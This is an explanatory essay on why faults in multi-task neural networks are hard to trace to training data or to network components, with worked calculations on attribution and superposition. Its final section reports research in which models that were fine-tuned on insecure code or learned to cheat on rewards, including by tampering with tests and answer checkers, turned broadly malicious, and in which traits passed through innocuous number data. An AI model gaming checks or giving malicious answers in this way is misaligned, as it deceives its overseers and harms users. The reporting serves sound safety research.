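# Why errors are hard to trace in neural networks that share knowledge across many tasks

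## What a shared network is and what tracing an error means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Many current networks use the same parameters for a wide range of jobs, such as translation, coding and reading images. An error in one job can therefore come from training meant for another, and anyone investigating it may have to look beyond the training for the job where it appeared. Tülu 3, an open language model from the research institute Ai2, sometimes answers an ordinary language question with computer code when the question contains formal words such as "elucidate". *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) links this to the model's coding examples. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset.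 This correlation suggests the cause but doesn't prove it.

### From one network per task to one network for all

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and passes them on, usually after a simple non-linear step. Training starts from random parameters. The training program feeds in a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are with a formula called the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives for each parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

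$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The program repeats this update for each batch. The rule keeps no record of why a parameter changed, and each new value overwrites the old one.

If engineers train a separate network for each task, they know which task's data to search when something goes wrong. A fault in a translator, for example, comes from the translator's training or from a bug in the code around it. The source becomes less certain as tasks share more of the network. The blog post *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* describes the most common arrangement, hard parameter sharing, in which all tasks use the same hidden layers (those between input and output) and each task has its own output layers. For task $t$ the network computes $h_t(g(x))$, where $g$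 is the shared part and $h_t$ is specific to the task. Only the loss on task $t$ changes the parameters in $h_t$, while the losses on all tasks change those in $g$. A fault in the shared layers therefore has more possible sources than a fault in one task's output layers, because it could come from training on any of the tasks.

Engineers accept this mainly because data is scarce. A network with few examples to learn from tends to fit chance details of those examples as well as the general pattern, which is known as overfitting. The overview cites a result that the risk of overfitting shared parameters is smaller than the risk for task-specific ones by a factor on the order of the number of tasks. It also describes "eavesdropping", which matters a good deal for tracing. Suppose task A depends on some property of the input that is hard to learn from A's examples and easy to learn from B's.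 A network that trains on both can learn the property from B and use it in A. The engineers wanted this, but it also means that part of the network's behaviour in task A comes from B's data. Sharing can do harm by the same route, since joint training on unrelated tasks may lower performance, an effect known as negative transfer.

Google's *MultiModel* (Kaiser and Gomez, 2017) was an early example of one network trained on very different kinds of data. It learned eight tasks together: speech recognition, image classification, image captioning, grammatical parsing, and translation from English to German and French and back. Small sub-networks converted sound, images or text into a common internal form, a shared encoder, mixer and decoder did most of the processing, and a signal given with the input selected the kind of output. The network did not beat the best existing results, but tasks with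 little data did better in joint training than alone. To the researchers' surprise, this held even between domains with little in common, so training on images could improve a language task. Tasks with plenty of data got slightly worse or not worse at all. The network also combined building blocks from several fields, and adding a block that a task did not need never hurt that task and usually helped it. The reason engineers included a part was therefore already a poor guide to which tasks benefited from it.

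MultiModel still had a separate component for each kind of input. So do most models in Gemma 4, Google's current family of downloadable models, which pass images through a vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters before the language model receives them. The 12-billion-parameter model drops the encoders. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters maps patches of an image into the language model's internal space. A similar projection maps raw sound, cut into 40-millisecond pieces of 640 numbers each. One decoder, the stack of layers that also handles text, does all the remaining processing. The image projection therefore holds about 0.3 percent of the network's parameters. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* gives speed and memory as the reasons for dropping the encoders.

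The change makes faults harder to trace. In the other Gemma 4 models, the encoders stay frozen during the main phase of training, so text or code in that phase cannot have altered them. But if the 12-billion-parameter model misreads a picture, training on text, code or sound may have shaped the parameters responsible as much as training on pictures did.

### Where a cause can enter

General models go through several stages of training, and each stage is a place where a cause can enter.

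In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of data in a vast collection. Gemma 4's collection includes web documents, code and images, plus audio for three of the five models. Most of this data isn't labeled by task. One web page may teach the model some vocabulary, arithmetic and law, and no record shows which of these a later answer drew on.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the pretrained model to imitate example responses. Developers assemble these examples from many datasets, each with its own purpose. For instance, Google DeepMind tried to reduce invented facts by including examples that encourage hedging and refusals, and reported better factual accuracy with no loss on other metrics. Checking other metrics is sensible because a dataset added for one purpose can change other behaviours, but the check covers only the behaviours that developers chose to measure.

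In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses instead of copying example answers. Each response receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a sum or from a second network that imitates human preferences. Looking for the cause of an error here means examining the reward rule, the responses it happened to score, and, if a second network did the scoring, that network's training data.

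Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A fault the student learns from the teacher may come from the teacher's own training, in which case the student's training data shows how the student acquired the fault but not what caused it.

These stages don't always occur in this order, and many models skip distillation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes a similar sequence for a large closed model, with pretraining followed by training on instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data. Ai2 went further with Tülu 3 by releasing the network's intermediate states. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists four for the 8-billion-parameter version: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final model after reinforcement learning. Anyone can ask all four the same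 question and see where a fault first appears.

Finding the stage of training where a fault first appears narrows the search, but a single stage can still contain a lot of data. Tülu 3's SFT stage, for example, used about 940,000 examples. Murray and colleagues report preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen behaviours from SFT, so the fault may also have come from an earlier stage than the one where it became visible.

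The base model may also come from another developer. Ai2, for example, built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that when developers adapt many models from one base, all of those models inherit its defects. Adapting a base model in this way is now routine. In the model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for spatial and physical reasoning, Google DeepMind (2026) names Gemini 3.5 Flash as its base. If Flash misjudged some type of scene, the robotics model could well do the same, and searching only the robotics data would not reveal the cause. Further training might also repair an inherited defect, or hide it in the situations that developers test, so developers have to check for inherited defects case by case.

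### Which training signal, and which component

An audit is an investigation that finds a model's faults and tries to establish where they came from. Auditors can try to trace an error to the training signal that caused it, meaning any example, dataset or reward that adjusted the parameters. They can also try to trace it to the component of the finished network that produced it, where a component is any part that can be studied by itself, from a single neuron to a large group of connected ones. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes both tasks as finding a function that assigns scores for a particular output. Data attribution scores the training examples, component attribution scores the parts of the network, and feature attribution, which the paper also includes, scores parts of the input. Tracing Tülu 3's unwanted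 code to the word "elucidate" identifies part of the input, and tracing it to the coding dataset identifies a source in training, but neither identifies a component.

A cause of an error is usually defined counterfactually, as something whose removal or replacement would have changed the error. Under this definition, the two questions require different tests.

- A training signal is a cause if a network trained in the same way without it, or with something else in its place, would not make the error.
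- A component is a cause if the same trained network, with that component switched off or its activity replaced, would not make the error.

Testing a training signal means changing the training and producing a new network, in which nearly every parameter may differ, while testing a component changes only a single run of the existing network. Retraining a large model can take months of computing, whereas rerunning it with one part switched off takes seconds, which partly explains why direct evidence on training causes is scarcer. Answering one question also doesn't answer the other. Suppose switching off a group of neurons stops the unwanted code. The developers then know where the error arises, but not which data to fix before they train the next model. If they instead retrain without the coding dataset and the error goes away, they know which data to fix, but not which part of the existing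 network to repair.

Chance complicates the definition, because training uses random starting values and a random order of batches. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, notes that two networks with different starting values will be influenced by different examples, even if they are trained on the same data in the same order. Retraining a single network without the suspect data is therefore weak evidence of whether that data caused the error. An investigator would ideally compare how often the error occurs across many runs with the data and many runs without it.

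Removing training data and replacing it can also give different results. Removing a coding dataset takes away both its formal wording and what it teaches about coding, and either loss might change the behaviour. Rewriting the same problems in plain words would test the effect of the wording alone.

The more serious problem arises when several causes are each enough to produce the error, because removing any one of them changes nothing and the test finds no cause. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) notes that, for input features, counterfactual methods mostly examine whether a feature was necessary, while other methods lean towards whether it was sufficient. The same problem arises with training data, and there is some evidence that it grows with scale. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) trained separate parts of an image-generating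 system on overlapping portions of a dataset, so they could remove an example's influence by switching off every part trained on it. As the dataset grew, they could attribute fewer outputs to a single source, and they could not attribute some outputs at all. Their system was an ensemble built for the purpose, and an ordinary shared network may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every error comes from a single training example.

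In ordinary software the two questions usually have the same answer. A programmer reproduces the failure, steps through the run to the line that computed the wrong value, and looks up in the version history who wrote that line and why. That line is both the faulty component and the place where the cause entered. Undoing the change and rerunning the test, which may take only minutes, shows whether the change caused the failure. Some software faults are harder to trace, such as those that depend on the timing of parallel processes or arise between two modules that each work correctly alone. Even so, a line of code changes only when somebody edits it, whereas a shared parameter has no author and its final value is its starting value plus all the small training steps, whichever task each step was for.

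### What "opaque" means here

Writers on the subject often call such networks opaque. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company or state may keep a system secret, the people it affects may lack the expertise to read it, or the scale and workings of machine learning may prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it. Sharing knowledge across tasks contributes to the third. Ai2 has published Tülu 3's parameters and training data, but the model still uses the same parameters for many tasks. Secrecy also limits who can start looking for an error's source, since an outsider can't search data that a company keeps to itself.

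Søgaard further divides the expert's difficulty into two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters came from its training data. He considers five properties of deep networks as possible sources of opacity: their size, their use of continuous values, their non-linearity, their reliance on internal quantities with no defined meaning, and their training on one batch of data after another. He tests each property by adding it to a model that people can follow, such as a small decision tree, and considering whether the model becomes opaque.

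By this test, size alone makes a model inference-opaque, because nobody can hold a million nested if-then rules in mind, however simple each rule is. A very large model isn't necessarily training-opaque, because in some types of model each parameter can be a simple statistic that anyone can recompute from the data. Incremental training causes training-opacity unless the method guarantees the same result for every order of the data. Søgaard gives the example of a network with only two parameters, each adjusted by thousands or millions of examples in an order that nobody recorded.

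Sharing between tasks isn't one of the five, but the same test applies. Suppose a simple spam filter that works by counting words pools its counts with a second task, such as sorting customer complaints. The tasks now share parameters, yet anyone with the two sets of counts can work out how much each task contributed to each parameter. By Søgaard's standard, then, sharing alone doesn't make a model training-opaque. Incremental training does, and sharing makes the consequences worse because the examples whose effects nobody can separate now come from every task the network has learned. Sharing therefore matters mainly for training-opacity, and so for the question of which training signal caused an error. It also affects the component question, since a part that serves several tasks can't be switched off for one of them without some risk to the others.

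Both of Søgaard's definitions contain the words "upon inspection". They describe what an expert can tell by looking at a network, and don't address what the expert could learn by retraining it on different data or interfering with its parts while it runs.

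## Mathematical reasons why sharing mixes causes

Retraining a network or switching off parts of it can still mislead an auditor, because a shared network combines the contributions of different tasks in ways that are hard to undo. Four small calculations show how this happens, each under assumptions that a real network may not meet.

### Gradients from different tasks add up

Suppose a network has one parameter, $w$, and gives $w$ as its answer to every question. Task A has 100 training examples with the correct answer 1, and task B has 100 with the correct answer 3. The loss is the squared error summed over all the examples:

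$$L(w) = 100(w-1)^2 + 100(w-3)^2$$

The gradient is $200(w-1) + 200(w-3)$, with one term from each task. It reaches zero at $w = 2$, where training settles, so the network's answers in task A are wrong by 1. A's data contains no mistakes, and training without B would give $w = 1$ and no error in A, so by the counterfactual definition B's data caused the error. The error also grows with the number of examples in B. If B had 300 examples, training would give $w = 2.5$ and A would be wrong by 1.5.

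The final weight doesn't show this, because training on 200 examples with the correct answer 2 would also give $w = 2$. A complete log of the updates would be of limited help. At $w = 2$, A's gradient still lowers the weight at every step and B's raises it by the same amount. If an auditor adds up each task's updates to measure its contribution, both totals keep growing in size as long as training continues, even though the weight has stopped moving.

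*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, meaning they point away from each other. With a single parameter, the cosine can only be 1 or −1. If $w$ starts at 0, both tasks raise it until it reaches 1, and they conflict only after that. But B's data moves the weight throughout training, even while doing so helps A. Two tasks' effects on a weight can therefore be just as mixed when the tasks don't conflict as when they conflict a lot.

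Conflict isn't harmful by itself, as Yu and colleagues point out, since averaging the gradients is the correct way to lower the combined loss. They hypothesise that it does damage when one task's gradient is much larger than the other's and the loss also curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and hurts the other task more. Their remedy, gradient surgery, removes from each conflicting gradient the part that opposes the other:

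$$g_A \leftarrow g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

This improved performance by more than 30 percentage points on some reinforcement-learning problems with several tasks, but it doesn't separate the causes. In the one-weight example, it deletes both gradients whenever $w$ is between 1 and 3. With small steps, training from 0 would stop just above 1, and training from 4 would stop just below 3, so A's error would depend on the starting value. In larger networks, the surgery may not reduce conflict much. *Recon* (2023) reports that such methods made conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more common in others. It instead finds the parameters that contribute most to the conflicts and gives each task a separate copy, so the tasks share less.

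Gradients add in any network trained on a summed loss. The error in A depends on the stronger assumption that one number has to serve both tasks. A network that can distinguish A's questions from B's, and has an extra parameter to represent the difference, could answer both correctly.

### Single effects need not add up to the joint effect

An auditor might try to measure B's influence one example at a time. Removing a single B example changes the weight from 2 to $397/199$, or about 1.995. This leave-one-out effect is about 0.005, so a hundred of them sum to about 0.5. Removing all of B at once moves the weight by 1, about twice that sum.

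| B examples removed | Weight after retraining | Actual change | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.251 |
| 90 | 1.182 | 0.818 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

The sum falls short because $w$ is an average, so each removal makes the remaining examples count for more. Removing the last B example moves the weight by about 0.02, four times as much as removing the first.

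Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a general version for linear regression. Suppose the data contains $c$ identical copies of an example, each with leverage $h$, a measure of how strongly an example pulls the fitted line towards itself. The effect of removing all the copies, divided by the effect of removing one, is

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

In the shared-weight example, $c = 100$ and $h = 1/200$, which gives 199, whereas simple addition would give 100. The ratio grows without limit as $ch$ approaches 1, so examples that seem negligible individually can have a large effect together. Hu and colleagues also found the opposite effect, which they call cancellation. Removing either of two examples alone may raise a prediction, but removing both may raise it less than removing just one of them.

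Influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects without retraining, usually score a group by adding up its members' scores. In the example, they would give exactly 0.005 per B example and 0.5 for the set. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, note that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining. For example, two near-duplicates each look influential alone, but adding both to the training data does little more than adding one.

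Whether effects seem to add up also depends on how the auditor measures the error. Suppose the auditor measures A's squared error instead of the weight. The squared error starts at 1, and removing one B example lowers it by about 0.01. A hundred such effects sum to 1.0025, and removing all of B lowers the squared error by 1, so the effects appear to add up almost perfectly. This is a coincidence. For half of B, the effects sum to a drop of 0.50, but the true drop is 0.56. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, make the general point that an example's influence depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the example and the way the model is retrained. They tested this on a simple image classifier, where they could compute the quantities accurately. They got significantly different rankings of the same training examples when they measured the classifier's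 loss on a test image and when they measured its raw score for the correct class. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also produced different rankings. Two auditors could therefore disagree about which data mattered most without either being wrong.

The fact that individual effects don't simply add up may matter less for ranking groups of examples than for measuring their effects. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of similar examples in each of five datasets, ranging from 0.25 to 25 percent of the data, and retrained the model without each group. The summed estimates were usually too small, often by a wide margin, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The models were logistic regressions, far simpler than a large shared network,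 and the paper also shows theoretically that the correlation need not hold in general.

### When either of two datasets is enough

If datasets C and D each contain enough bad examples to teach the network the same fault, both leave-one-out effects are zero, although removing both datasets would remove the fault. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Ordinary duplication can produce it. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) reports leave-one-out values for a small set of points, using a classifier that labels a new point by a vote of its five nearest neighbours. Three points had nonzero values, but copying every point once reduced all the values to zero.

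One response is to look at what a dataset does in every possible combination with the others. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by adding the datasets one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the outcome when it arrives. In the order C, D, the fault appears with C and D adds nothing. In the order D, C, it appears with D. Each dataset therefore gets a value of ½. For $n$ datasets the formula is

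$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $S$ runs over all the combinations that leave out dataset $i$, and $v(S)$ is the outcome of training on $S$, here 1 if the fault appears and 0 if it doesn't.

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed this value for training data and derived it from conditions they consider fair. A dataset that never changes the outcome gets zero. Two datasets that always have the same effect get equal values. If the outcome is a sum of separate scores, a dataset's value is the sum of its values for each score. Only one formula meets these conditions and also makes all the values sum to the total. The equal split between C and D thus follows from a decision to treat interchangeable datasets alike. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that someone who merely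 copies a dataset would receive half of its value. An auditor could similarly object to blaming a copy as much as the original.

Other conventions divide the blame differently. The Banzhaf value, which Zhang and colleagues use, gives every combination of the other datasets the same weight. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains that a cause's degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before it became decisive. In an election won 11–0, five votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

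| Measure | Three datasets, any one enough for the fault | Eleven votes in favour, six needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/11 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | about 1/4 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/6 |

These numbers are all correct, but a developer can't use them to predict what deleting one dataset will do. C has a Shapley value of ½, but deleting it would leave the fault unchanged. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data owners and a test that covers three kinds of data. If each owner holds a different kind, losing any owner lowers accuracy by a third. If owners 1 and 2 both hold the same two kinds and owner 3 holds the remaining one, losing owner 1 has no effect on accuracy, while losing owner 3 lowers it by a third. All three owners have a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. The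 paper also proves that, without assumptions about how the outcome depends on the data, comparing two groups of data by their Shapley values can be no better than guessing. The formula reduces the outcomes for every combination of datasets to one number per dataset, so with 20 datasets, about a million outcomes become 20 values.

Real training data may have enough structure to make the values more useful. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, found that sums of Shapley values predict a model's overall accuracy poorly but are much better at predicting whether it gets a single test example right. Their proof assumes that each training example either only ever helps with that test example or only ever hurts, and exceptions were rare in their experiments. This is encouraging for audits, which often start from a single error. But the auditor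 still has to know the threshold at which the summed values change the answer from right to wrong. For C and D, the threshold is at most ½, because one dataset is enough to make the answer wrong.

The same difficulty applies to components. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares it to two children throwing rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. In a network this can happen when an output levels off. Suppose two neurons each add 10 to a signal that starts at −5, and the S-shaped logistic function converts the total to the probability of an error. With both neurons on, that probability is almost exactly 1. Switching off one lowers it to 0.993, and switching off both lowers it to 0.007. An auditor who switches off one neuron at a time and ignores small effects would miss both.

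It is uncertain how common this is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components produce the same effect, each usually adds a measurable amount, which tests of one component at a time can detect. There was already evidence of a related problem, in which one component takes over only after another is switched off.

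### Features that overlap

A network can also mix tasks in its internal activity. In many networks, a feature (a recognisable property of the input) corresponds to a direction in that activity, and the feature's measured strength is how far the activity extends in that direction. If two features' directions are at right angles, activity along one doesn't affect the measurement of the other. But a layer can have only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap.

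Suppose a layer with two neurons stores five features, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. When one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours each give a false reading of $\cos 72° = 0.31$. The other two give readings of $\cos 144° = -0.81$. Many networks use a step called a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and so removes the negative readings. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading would remove the false positive ones too, but it would also lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

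Interference is worse when two features are active together. If they are 144 degrees apart, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, and the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Later parts of the network would then receive a signal for the absent feature more than three times as strong as the signal for either present feature. If the present features came from medical text and the absent one was used for translation, the way the network stores medical knowledge could cause a translation error.

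Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $b$ is an adjustable offset. The experimenters gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in, then varied the sparsity, which is the probability that a given feature is absent from an input. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five in a pentagon.

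The explanation is a trade-off between the benefit of storing a feature and the interference it causes. Without the ReLU, and with all features equally important, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i \left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum is the error from features that the network fails to store, and the second is the error from overlap. Storing two features and dropping three gives an error of 3, while storing all five as a pentagon gives 7.5, so a purely linear network should drop three. With the ReLU and only one feature active at a time, negative overlaps add no error, so the pentagon's error falls to about 0.95 and it becomes the better choice. Sparsity makes it rare for features to occur together. If each of the five features is present half the time, two or more occur together in 81 percent of inputs, but if each is present a tenth of the time,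 the figure is 8 percent. Training can then favor storing three more features despite large errors on a few inputs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this interference as distortion traded for capacity.

Errors caused by interference may therefore appear only with unusual combinations of features, which an auditor's ordinary tests seldom include. It is also hard to attribute these errors to single neurons. If one of the five directions lies along the first neuron, switching off that neuron erases the corresponding feature and distorts the other four.

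The calculation assumes that features are directions and that there are more of them than the network has room for. It also exaggerates the overlap by using only two dimensions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an enormous number of directions can be almost at right angles to one another, which keeps each false reading small. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains the behaviour of real neurons.

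### More than one explanation can fit

Even complete knowledge of a network's internal activity may leave more than one explanation of how it produces an answer. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available evidence fits several values of it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether explanations of networks have this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, or set of connected neurons, that could carry out the computation alone. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them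 incompatible with one another.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as the researchers trained a single network on more logic functions, up to four, and then showed no significant change. They had expected this fall, reasoning that a network with more tasks has less spare capacity for redundant routes. So although sharing makes it harder to tell which task's data determined a weight, it may sometimes leave fewer possible explanations of how the network computes its answers. These were tiny networks with simple tasks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ.

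*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates two sources of the ambiguity. Underspecification occurs when there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, for example when the evidence consists only of inputs and outputs. Restricting which kinds of explanation are acceptable reduces it. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several routes that are each sufficient to produce the same behavior, and the paper recommends more targeted interventions to tell them apart. An auditor who finds one circuit that reproduces an error should therefore check whether the error persists when that circuit is disabled.

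### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google gave engineers the rule that "changing anything changes everything." They argue that a trained model mixes its input signals, so a change in one input can alter the weight that training gives to all the others. Changes to training settings, sampling methods or the choice of data can have the same effect. In the shared-weight example, changing B's correct answer from 3 to 3.2 moves $w$ to 2.1 and raises A's error from 1 to 1.1, even though task A is unchanged.

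The rule doesn't say how much everything changes, and neither do the calculations above. A small addition to the first example shows why. Give each task its own correction, so that the network answers $w + c_A$ in task A and $w + c_B$ in task B. Let the loss be the average squared error in A plus the average squared error in B, and add a penalty of $\lambda(c_A^2 + c_B^2)$ for using the corrections. Penalties on large parameters are common in training. The weight stays at 2, and A's error becomes

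$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the corrections carry no penalty, $\lambda$ is 0 and B's data causes no error in A. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the error is 0.09, at $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.5, and as $\lambda$ grows the error approaches the original 1. Large networks have many parameters that could act as corrections, but researchers can't work out from theory alone how freely training uses them, how much the training datasets duplicate one another, or how often overlapping features are active together. They have to measure these quantities, which determine how large the effects are in a real model.

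## Experiments that change one part of the training data

Researchers can measure how widely training on one task affects a network by changing that training and then testing the network on everything else. An audit works in reverse, starting with an effect and looking for the change that caused it. These experiments can show that a dataset can cause a certain fault, but not that the same fault in another model came from similar data. Auditors can still use the results to decide which sources to suspect.

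### Help and harm in vision networks

Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, compared networks trained on tasks A and B with networks trained on A alone. They argued that the difference in accuracy on A is the net result of two effects, and measured each one. Transfer is the share of the A-only network's wrong answers that the joint network gets right, and interference is the share of the A-only network's right answers that the joint network gets wrong. Early studies of joint training mostly compared accuracy, and credited any gain on A to transfer from B.

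Suppose the A-only network classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly. The joint network gets 540 of those 600 right, plus 60 of the other 400. Interference is therefore 10 percent (60 of 600) and transfer is 15 percent (60 of 400), and on 120 images exactly one of the two networks is correct. Both networks are 60 percent accurate, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would wrongly conclude that B's data had no effect on A.

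Zhang and colleagues trained 108 joint networks on pairs of three image collections, at four sizes from 29,000 to 1.8 million parameters. On one collection, joint training reduced the accuracy of the smallest networks despite some transfer, while the largest networks became more accurate even though some interference remained. Larger networks generally had more transfer and less interference, as expected if spare parameters let a network keep tasks apart. Pairing a task with a more similar one usually increased transfer but had no clear effect on interference, so similarity is a poor guide to which dataset caused the interference. The trends are more informative than the absolute transfer and interference scores, which are partly due to chance, because two networks trained on the same collection alone from different starting values would also disagree about some images.

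### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The joint networks in that study learned closely related tasks. In language models, training on one task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. The model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of test cases. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to 20 percent of a selected set of ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50 percent. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or recommended that AI enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent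 misalignment.

Betley and colleagues then changed the dataset to find out which part of it mattered. Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the requests explicitly asked for it, for example for educational purposes. The insecure responses were therefore not enough to cause the misconduct by themselves. The researchers suggest that the implied intent makes the difference, since a programmer who slips flaws into someone's code unasked is behaving badly, while one who writes them for a security lesson is not. An auditor who searched only the responses could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one, because both contain the same code.

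In another experiment, the training data contained only numbers. The researchers told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", collected 14,927 number sequences from it, and removed the instruction from the data. Numbers such as 666 and 911 were common in the sequences. Models trained on the sequences also gave malicious answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of code also raised the rate of bad answers, even in some models that had looked fine when questioned normally. An auditor who tests only in plain conversation could therefore miss a fault that came from coding data.

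The effect doesn't seem to depend on earlier safety training, because it also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained. That test was harder to interpret because the pretrained model answered every question with code. The researchers had to embed the questions in a programming task, where insecure code and malicious answers are hard to tell apart. Later work has linked emergent misalignment to an internal feature, which is evidence about a component of the model rather than the training data.

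It is unclear how often this happens by accident. The main test had eight questions, another language model judged the answers, and most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples in a mixture contained insecure code, so a few bad files in a large coding dataset may well not have this effect.

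### Cheating that spreads

Rewards can have similarly broad effects. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a simple reinforcement-learning environment with such loopholes. Over four or five training runs per setting, models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned on other tests. Closing the loopholes reduced the spread of misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, which presents the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. As with requested insecure code, the same conduct generalises less when the prompt makes it legitimate.

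Evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used three tests of deception to compare versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o that reward-hacked with versions that did not, and called the result "suggestive evidence" that undesirable behaviour spreads.

Models can also learn to cheat during SFT. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) describes a task in which a model can either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. The researchers could verify the arithmetic separately, so they knew when a model had cheated. Student models learned to cheat when only 1 percent of their SFT examples, taken from another model's outputs, contained cheating. The behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original task. An auditor who looked only at the reinforcement-learning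 stage would find a reward with a loophole and might blame that alone. The 1 percent is far less than the 75 percent in the insecure-code experiment, so there is no general threshold below which bad examples are harmless.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these cases, someone who read the training data closely could have found something wrong with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used training data with no fault that a reader could find. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, then had it continue number sequences. A filter kept only outputs made of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these outputs and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different ways. It named owls more than 60 percent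 of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

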